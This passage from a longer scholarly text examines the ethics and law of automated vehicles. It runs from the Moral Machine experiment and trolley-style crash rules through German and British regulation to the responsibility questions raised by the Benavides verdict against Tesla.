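People were less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. When they imagined riding with a relative, they rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. They also opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

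Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person wants everyone else to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers. They warn that a law requiring such cars could cause more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, automated cars would kill 200, and a rule that sacrifices passengers would save two more lives a year. Each day of delay would then cause 800/365, or about 2.2, extra deaths, which is more than the number of lives the rule would save in a year.

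The example depends on the law delaying the switch to driverless cars, and the evidence for that is weak. The participants, who earned 25 cents each, were saying how they would feel about a product that wasn't for sale. Also, passengers in a driverless taxi don't choose its software, though they might avoid a company that they thought would sacrifice them.

Carmakers cannot simply give buyers what they prefer. In 2016, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, but he withdrew the statement after a public outcry (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

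### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers and several colleagues then built a website, the Moral Machine, which showed visitors a car that was bound to kill one of two groups. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included babies, doctors, criminals and pets. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

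The dilemmas varied nine factors at once: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it was

ΔP = P(saving a younger character) − P(saving an older one) = 0.49

Since visitors had to save one group or the other, this means they saved the younger group about three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally and people of high status. They had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

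The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for saving the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for saving the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

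People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A single worldwide rule about jaywalkers would therefore suit some countries better than others.

With 40 million decisions, chance hardly affects the averages. But the visitors chose to take part, and a huge sample doesn't correct for that. Awad and colleagues concede that the sample may not match any country's population. Still, countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly random.

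### Whether people want equal treatment

The website did not let people choose to treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, and gave only some of them that option. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it.

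Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in the other options but not in the equal-treatment option. When Bigman and Gray reworded that option to mention killing, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. The Moral Machine had also let visitors set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. The 585,531 people who used the sliders most often chose equal treatment for sex, fitness and status, but not for age. Each slider started at an estimate based on the person's earlier clicks, which may have influenced where they left it.

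Both methods therefore support ignoring sex, fitness and status, but age remains disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair's book reports that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's reworded survey wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and thinks the two figures are swapped.

The published papers support the book. Awad and colleagues report that equal treatment was the top choice on every question except whether to save more people. Bigman and Gray name lawfulness as the only substantial change in the reworded survey, and a reversal on saving more people would have been a far bigger change.

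### Real crashes are uncertain

Nyholm and Jilles Smids, another philosopher, pointed out in 2016 that a car's software has only probabilities, whereas in a trolley case everyone knows who will die. Suppose that staying on course gives each of five people a 10% chance of dying, while swerving gives one person a 60% chance. Staying on course causes 0.5 deaths on average and swerving causes 0.6, so swerving, the usual answer to the trolley problem, would be the worse option.

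Geoff Keeling, a philosopher who defends the comparison, replies that such cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and show what matters by leaving out everything else. This is a fair defence of using them to ask whether the number of people affected should count at all, but it does not help an engineer decide how much extra risk one person may bear so that five others face less. Planners already deal with this problem of risk distribution in ordinary traffic.

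Trolley cases also leave out blame. The people on the tracks are equally innocent, but real crashes often happen because somebody was reckless. The philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both argue that this can make it fair for some people to bear more of the danger than others.

### Braking is usually best

Rebecca Davnall, another philosopher, argues that a car with working brakes should always brake hard in a straight line. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h when five people appear 10 metres ahead, and its tires can slow it or push it sideways at 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes immediately, it hits them at about 21 km/h. To move a distance w sideways with all its grip, it needs a distance of

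d = v × √(2w/a)

Swerving 2 metres sideways takes 9.8 metres of road, so the car can just miss the five people. But it would hit anyone standing beside them at nearly 50 km/h, with almost six times the energy of an impact at 21 km/h. Hitting one person at the higher speed may well be worse than hitting five at the lower speed.

The argument is weaker at higher speeds, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve clear rises only in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h, the car needs 48 metres to stop but only about 20 to swerve clear. If the five people are 20 metres ahead, a braking car would still hit them at about 77 km/h and probably kill several, so "always" is too strong. However, a car that swerves at 100 km/h may lose control, and its sensors may have missed somebody.

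Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, wants braking to be the default for this reason. A United Nations regulation for level 3 cars already comes close. It lets them swerve only if three conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path.
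- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

The second condition appears to settle the trolley case for these cars, since they may not swerve into one person to save five. They may still swerve into an empty lane.

Brakes can fail, as they do in the Moral Machine's scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen to some of them. Both points are reasons to have a rule for unavoidable crashes, but neither shows that such crashes are a large part of road safety.

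### Sensors cannot tell ages or roles

The Moral Machine's scenarios assumed that a car could identify with certainty that one pedestrian was a doctor and another was homeless. Real cars cannot reliably detect age, sex or status, and Hölzer notes that they sometimes miscount people, for example when one pedestrian hides another. Awad and colleagues agree that the assumption was technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the study manageable.

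Today's sensors cannot tell a doctor from a homeless person, which is a good reason not to build a car that chooses by status now. But sensors improve, so this limitation is a poor basis for a permanent rule. If it is wrong for a car to prefer the doctor, it will still be wrong when a camera can tell the two apart.

Ignoring a feature such as age doesn't guarantee equal protection. Children are smaller and harder to detect, so a car whose software never considers age may still be more likely to hit them. Engineers can address this by labeling children in the training images and measuring how often the car fails to detect them. They may therefore need data about age to protect children equally, even if the car must not use age to choose a victim.

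### Popular preference does not settle what is right

The philosopher John Harris objects that societies should settle questions of life and death by careful moral and legal deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. The Moral Machine's researchers answer that ethicists' work would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars. They do not claim the majority is right, and say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy.

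Paulo and Kirchmair try to combine public preferences with moral theories. They first discard preferences that reflect bias or a badly designed survey. They then favour policies that fit both the remaining preferences and established moral theories, and use human rights to break ties. For example, the Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, but 61.1% of people in Bigman and Gray's reworded survey wanted equal treatment regardless of age. Utilitarians would save the young because they have more years to live, while Kantians would forbid the distinction. Human rights law generally bans age discrimination, so under this approach the car should ignore age.

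Hölzer replies that Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how to weigh preferences against theories when they conflict, and that human rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the others to adopt. Paulo and Kirchmair's recommendations include saving the greater number and limiting active interference, which conflict when a car must either hit five people ahead or swerve into one person to the side.

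### What people in the industry think

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles, and asked them about two hypothetical crashes. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or their ages, to find out what would change the experts' minds.

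| Consideration | Experts who relied on it |
|---|---|
| Saving more people | 17 |
| Obeying traffic rules | 10 |
| Who was responsible for the danger | 10 |
| The victims' character or value to society | 5 |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 |

Some experts relied on more than one consideration, and six avoided answering. Eight held that the person in the car, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling, and they still opposed letting the car swerve onto the pavement when the details were changed. A few who favoured saving more people gave the practical reason that one person's movements are easier to predict than a group's.

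Milford and colleagues recruited mostly Western experts, some through other participants, and asked each different follow-up questions. The counts therefore show which reasons experts find persuasive, but not how common each view is in the industry. Five of the experts would judge people's character, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to individual engineers.

### The German rules

In June 2017, an ethics commission gave Germany's transport minister 20 guidelines for automated driving, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The guidelines put human life ahead of animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE.

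Scholars disagree about whether the guidelines allow a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues think the guidelines leave this open, while Milford and colleagues think they forbid sacrificing innocent people for the benefit of others. The two readings are compatible if engineers may design cars to injure fewer people overall but may not direct a car at somebody who was not involved. The guidelines also state that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it.

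Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on personal features binding. It covers level 4 vehicles, and Hölzer lists three requirements for their accident-avoidance systems:

1. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

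### What an engineer can program from them

Some of this can be written directly into software. A car that must hit either a parked van or a pedestrian should hit the van if its occupants will survive. The software that scores paths must not use age or sex, even to estimate harm, although an older person is more likely to die in the same collision. The ethical planner described earlier already leaves both out.

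But a ban on personal features only rules out certain reasons for choosing. As Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, explain, impartiality is a rule about how not to decide, and engineers have to add another rule that produces a decision. Three obvious candidates all ignore age and sex, yet give different results:

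| Situation | Stay on course | Choose at random | Save the most lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman ahead, a man to the side | The woman dies | Each has a 50% chance of dying | Gives no answer |
| Three people ahead, one to the side | Three die | Two die on average | One dies |
| A mother and child ahead; swerving left kills only the child, swerving right only the mother | Both die | 1.33 die on average | Swerve, but in either direction |

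When Paulo and colleagues asked people about choices between two individuals, staying on course was the most popular of the impartial rules they tested. In the mother and child's case, staying on course kills someone the car could have saved, which is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement to reduce harm. An engineer could instead program the car to choose at random among the options that save the most lives.

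The law's three requirements also leave open how to compare one probable death with several serious injuries, and whether a passenger counts the same as a pedestrian. It is unclear, too, what counts as a personal characteristic. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, minimising harm means hitting the one with the helmet. An engineer could argue that the law allows the car to consider the helmet because wearing one is not a personal characteristic like age or sex, but doing so would punish people for protecting themselves.

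## Whether machines should make moral decisions, and who answers for them

German law rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but engineers still have to program a rule for choosing one. Some philosophers argue that machines should not make moral decisions at all, while others argue that keeping machines out of them would lead to deaths. Either way, machines will sometimes hurt people, and courts and regulators will then have to decide who is responsible.

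Many of the objections come from debates about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. An argument that applies to weapons may not apply to cars, because killing is usually an intended result of using a weapon but not of using a car.

### Acting for moral reasons

Suppose a machine always reached the decision that a wise person would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something would still be wrong. Their argument about weapons runs roughly as follows:

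1. Anyone who decides to kill should do so for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, because it does not believe anything or care about anyone.
3. Therefore, people should not leave decisions to kill to a machine, even one that decides correctly.

They support the claim about reasons with the example of a soldier who enlists for the chance to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. Sending this soldier into battle seems wrong, even if he obeys every rule of war. But the example may trouble us because of the soldier's hatred, which a machine does not have. A soldier who feels nothing is more like a machine, and sending him into battle is less obviously wrong.

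The argument is even weaker for cars. A driver who stops at a crossing only to avoid a fine protects pedestrians just as well as one who stops out of concern for them. If caring drivers injured five pedestrians over a given distance and machines that felt no concern injured one, most pedestrians would reasonably prefer the machines. Purves and colleagues themselves hoped their objections would not count against civilian machines.

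Caring about people can still affect results. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe a common concern that robots will lack the empathy people need to make moral decisions. A driver who imagines being a road worker behind a row of cones has a reason to stay out of the closed lane, even without a rule about cones. A machine needs another way to get such cases right, and tests can show whether it has one.

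### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Purves and colleagues also object that nobody can write down moral judgement as a complete set of rules. Gerdes's rule about crossing the centre line, for example, has an exception for avoiding a collision, and a limit on that exception when another car is coming. The limit may need its own exception if that car is still far away. A machine that only follows rules will eventually meet a case where the rules give the wrong answer.

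However, software that learns from examples does not follow rules that somebody wrote, and people also learn much of their judgement from examples. Purves and colleagues reply that a machine that imitated good judgement would still not act for the right reasons. This reply makes their objection about rules depend on their objection about motives.

A car doesn't need to handle all of morality either. It chooses a speed and a position, and its rules don't have to be perfect, only better than a hurried driver's decisions. Suppose that over some distance a driver meets 50 dangerous situations and handles 10% of them badly, while a machine that brakes earlier meets only 10 and handles 20% badly. The machine is more likely to handle a given situation badly, but it makes two bad decisions in total while the driver makes five.

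AI Impacts' essay *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines able to help with a wide range of tasks would have to make their own moral judgements if they are to be good. That is plausible for a general assistant, because nobody could list in advance every situation it will face. Driving is a narrower task, but Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and police signals shows that a list of traffic rules doesn't cover everything a driver has to handle.

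### Harm with nobody to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly answerable. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn create such gaps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
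3. Therefore, it is not fair to hold them responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argues, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might choose badly, or a commander who did not choose the target. He also thinks blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.

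Makers can often predict how frequently a learning machine will do harm, even though Matthias is right that they cannot predict everything it does. Suppose a company's cars injure someone once every million miles on average. If they drive 10 million miles, the company can expect about ten injuries without knowing where any of them will happen. It can decide whether ten is acceptable, set aside money for the victims and look for ways to reduce the number. Others can then fairly judge its decision to put the cars on the road.

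People can also be answerable without deserving punishment. They may owe an explanation, compensation or a repair. If a stray particle did cause the dive on JetBlue 1230, probably nobody deserves punishment. Airbus would still owe an explanation and a repair, because engineers have long known that particles can flip bits.

Sparrow's claim that somebody must be responsible for each death is hard to apply to roads. When a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel and kills a cyclist, nobody is to blame, yet few people conclude that driving is wrong. War may be different because soldiers kill on purpose.

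Road crashes more often have too many candidates for blame than too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible, because people and machines share tasks and affect one another. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the operator, the victim, Uber and the state of Arizona, and the difficulty was in dividing the responsibility among them.

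### Whether anyone needs a moral machine

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins ask whether anyone has given a good reason to build artificial moral agents, which are machines that can reason about right and wrong. They do not argue that such machines are impossible.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the usual reasons for building machines that make moral decisions. Supporters argue that moral reasoning would stop machines from hurting people, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider that a matter of safety. A lift can reopen its doors when they touch a hand without any moral reasoning. Supporters also hope that building moral machines would help us understand human morality, but researchers could study such machines without selling them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that companies should not develop them for sale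 until somebody gives better reasons.

This is a convincing argument against a car that works out its own moral views, because pedestrians gain nothing from a car that might reconsider how much they matter. But engineers still have to make choices. A lift door can simply stop, while a car passing a cyclist has to leave some gap, and any gap favours somebody. Engineers have to decide how wide that gap should be, even if they call it a safety setting.

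### What refusing would cost

Any driving software divides risk among people, even if its programmers never think about it. Programmers who treat a cyclist and a lorry as identical obstacles have still made a moral decision, and probably a bad one. It is better to make such decisions deliberately, because people can then debate and test a rule before any car uses it.

A machine also applies its rule the same way after hours of driving, whoever is crossing the road. However, learned software may respond differently to two scenes that look alike to a person, and a company can change how its cars behave with an update.

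These points show that automated driving involves moral choices, but not that machines should drive, since people could go on driving themselves. The argument for letting machines drive depends on safety:

1. Automated cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.
2. Banning or delaying them would therefore cost lives.
3. Nobody should impose that cost without a reason strong enough to justify the deaths.
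4. The objections to moral decisions by machines are not that strong.
5. Therefore, people should allow automated cars.

Waymo's record supports the safety claim for injuries in the cities where its cars drive, but not yet for deaths or for other companies' cars.

Even if automated cars reduce road deaths, they may kill some people who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this worry, and Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin respond to it in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars would save 850 of those people but kill 50 others, reducing the total to 200. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that nobody knows beforehand who will die. Each person's yearly risk falls from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, so everyone has a reason to accept the change.

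Their reply works only if the risk falls for everyone. If cyclists' deaths rose from 20 to 30 a year while everyone else's fell, cyclists would have a fair complaint, even if far fewer people died overall.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it is unfair to blame a user for failing to prevent a crash if the user never had a real chance to intervene. They would rather have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all of them take the same risk and only luck determines whose car hits somebody. That would compensate victims reliably, but it would give manufacturers little reason to improve their cars unless insurers could recover money from the manufacturers.

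### If machines become much safer

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but is far more favourable to driverless cars. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that companies should not sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should become illegal once the cars are safer. They compare human driving at that point to drunk driving, which governments ban because it puts other people at much more risk than necessary. Sober drivers would also put others at much more risk than necessary if a safer machine could drive them instead.

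According to Waymo, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, though the gap is probably smaller for careful drivers. Banning human driving would leave some people unable to travel unless driverless cars were affordable and worked on farm tracks, in snow and in towns that no company has mapped. A ban on drunk driving restricts people much less, because they can drive again the next day. The case for banning human driving is therefore stronger in a city centre full of cheap driverless taxis than across a whole country.

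### Choosing the rule and carrying it out

A middle position is that people should decide the rule and machines should carry it out. This means little unless the machine's behaviour stays connected to what those people decided. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), give two conditions for this connection:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
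- Tracing: at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to steer or press a button. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the light means, takes part in the decision but doesn't meaningfully control it.

A rocket's destruct rule can meet both conditions well. The reason for destroying a rocket is to protect people on the ground, and a rule that fires the charges when the impact point crosses a line near a town responds to that reason. Safety staff write and approve the rule before the flight and can know what it will do.

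Kairos, the Japanese rocket that blew itself up while on course, met the conditions less well. Its computer destroyed it in response to a software reset that by itself endangered nobody. The self-destruct rule traces back to Space One's engineers, but they had not fully tested it, so they were answerable for a rule they only partly understood.

A learned driving system is harder to judge. Suppose engineers train it to slow down for children, but most of the children in its training data are near school signs. It may have learned to slow down for the signs instead. Tests near school signs would not reveal the difference, which might first appear when a child runs out on a street with no sign. To check tracking, engineers need tests that separate the reason from whatever usually accompanies it, such as tests with only a sign or only a child.

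Tracing is harder too, because engineers may be unable to explain why the software chose a particular path. But the condition does not require anyone to follow every calculation. A manager who knows where the system fails, and approves it only for situations in which it has passed its tests, could meet the condition. A manager who approves it because the average results look good probably does not. Engineers can also set written limits, such as rejecting any path that comes too close to a cyclist, and let the learned software choose among the remaining paths.

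The two conditions do not settle whose reasons should prevail. A car could follow its maker's decision to put passengers' safety far ahead of pedestrians', and a manager could understand that decision and accept responsibility for it. People would then have meaningful control over the car even though the decision was a bad one.

### Blame and the nearest operator

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with limited control can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

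Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Air France 447. The pilots of Air France 447 made serious mistakes, but after the computers had returned control to them at a height where neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand. Case studies like these show that operators can get too much of the blame, but they don't show how often this happens.

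Tempe fits the pattern because prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. The helper in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off could also be blamed. Waymo designed the question and decided that one person's answer was enough, but the helper looks like the sole cause because the car drove on in response to that answer.

People can also use the idea to excuse too much. An operator who neglects to watch the road deserves some of the blame. It is fairer to consider what the operator could realistically have done with the training, warning and time the company provided.

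### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle who answers for driverless cars before they become common. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets ministers authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road to intervene. Ministers judge safety using a statement of principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than that of the average driver, and for safer roads overall.

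The Act divides responsibility among three parties:

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| A company designated for each authorised car | Making sure the car can still drive itself safely and legally |
| A licensed operator, when nobody aboard is in charge | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |
| The "user-in-charge", a person aboard who could take over | Being fit and qualified to drive, and driving properly after taking over |

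While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The UK Parliament set limits on this immunity. If the car requests a takeover, the immunity ends when the allotted time runs out, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with the user's lack of response. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. It also excludes people who tamper with a car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

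If a user takes over in the middle of a dangerous situation and an offence results from what the car did earlier, the user is immune as long as they then drive as well as one could expect of a careful and competent driver. This deals with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's worry about blaming people who had no real chance to prevent a crash. But a level 2 system like Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so its driver would get no immunity.

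The Act can also make individuals inside a company answerable. A company that gives ministers false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits an offence. Individuals can face up to five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk that then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who consents to the company's original offence commits it too.

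Regulations may also require the company to nominate a person responsible for the information, who shares the company's guilt unless they took all reasonable precautions. This resembles the tracing condition, because somebody has to understand the information and accept responsibility for it. But if the company nominates a junior employee with little power over what engineers report, that person could become the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

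These offences punish dishonesty about risk, not the crash itself. When an authorised car breaks a traffic law, ministers can order the designated company to prevent a repeat or to compensate people, and they can suspend the authorisation. They cannot give the company such orders if the licensed operator's failure to meet its own requirements wholly caused the violation. The operator might therefore have to answer for a mistake like the one about the school bus.

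In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles for judging safety. One, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This principle addresses the complaint cyclists might have, but it doesn't specify how much extra risk is disproportionate.

The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early trials will be too small to test one. If careful drivers injured someone once every million miles, a fleet would have to drive about three million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. The department also left out a principle on explaining the car's decisions, which it wants other parts of the regulations to cover.

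No driver benefits from the immunity yet, because ministers cannot authorise a car until the statement of principles takes effect. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government planned to submit the statement for approval in 2027. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full system. A 2018 law had already let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had listed none by June 2026, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

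A pilot scheme offers companies a quicker route to running driverless taxis and buses. Applications opened on 22 May 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). London's first robotaxi service did not use the scheme. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars, which Wayve runs with Uber, have private hire licences, and the law requires a human driver in such vehicles.

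### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

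Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Before the trial, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out facts that were largely undisputed:

| Against McGee | Against Tesla |
|---|---|
| He pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that the system applied on such roads | Its manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could use it on this one |
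| He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away | The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake |
| He knew that responding to stop signs was his job | The system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, but he could often resume using it after shifting into park and back |

At 62 mph, a car takes 11 seconds to travel 1,000 feet, so an attentive driver would have had ample time to stop. A visual alert appeared only about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was 46 metres away. Even if McGee had been looking and had reacted instantly, the car would have needed 48 metres to stop, braking at 8 metres per second squared. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off emergency braking.

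In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensatory damages was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

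It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most US states a driver who was 67% to blame would have collected nothing. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. Tesla could therefore be one-third responsible for many crashes but pay damages for few of them.

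Business groups want an appeals court to overturn the verdict. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It objects that the jury blamed Tesla for leaving out three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Such braking could respond to hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. The groups also warn that huge verdicts will discourage companies from developing safety features. In *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

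The business groups are right that readier braking causes more false alarms, which were also Uber's reason for delaying its brakes. But blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads would not make a car brake for phantom hazards. The Model S already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so its software could apparently tell highways from other roads. The IIHS also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which weakens the warning about innovation.

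Causation is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Still, a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up quickly.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge had earlier sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*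 (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the whole verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash.
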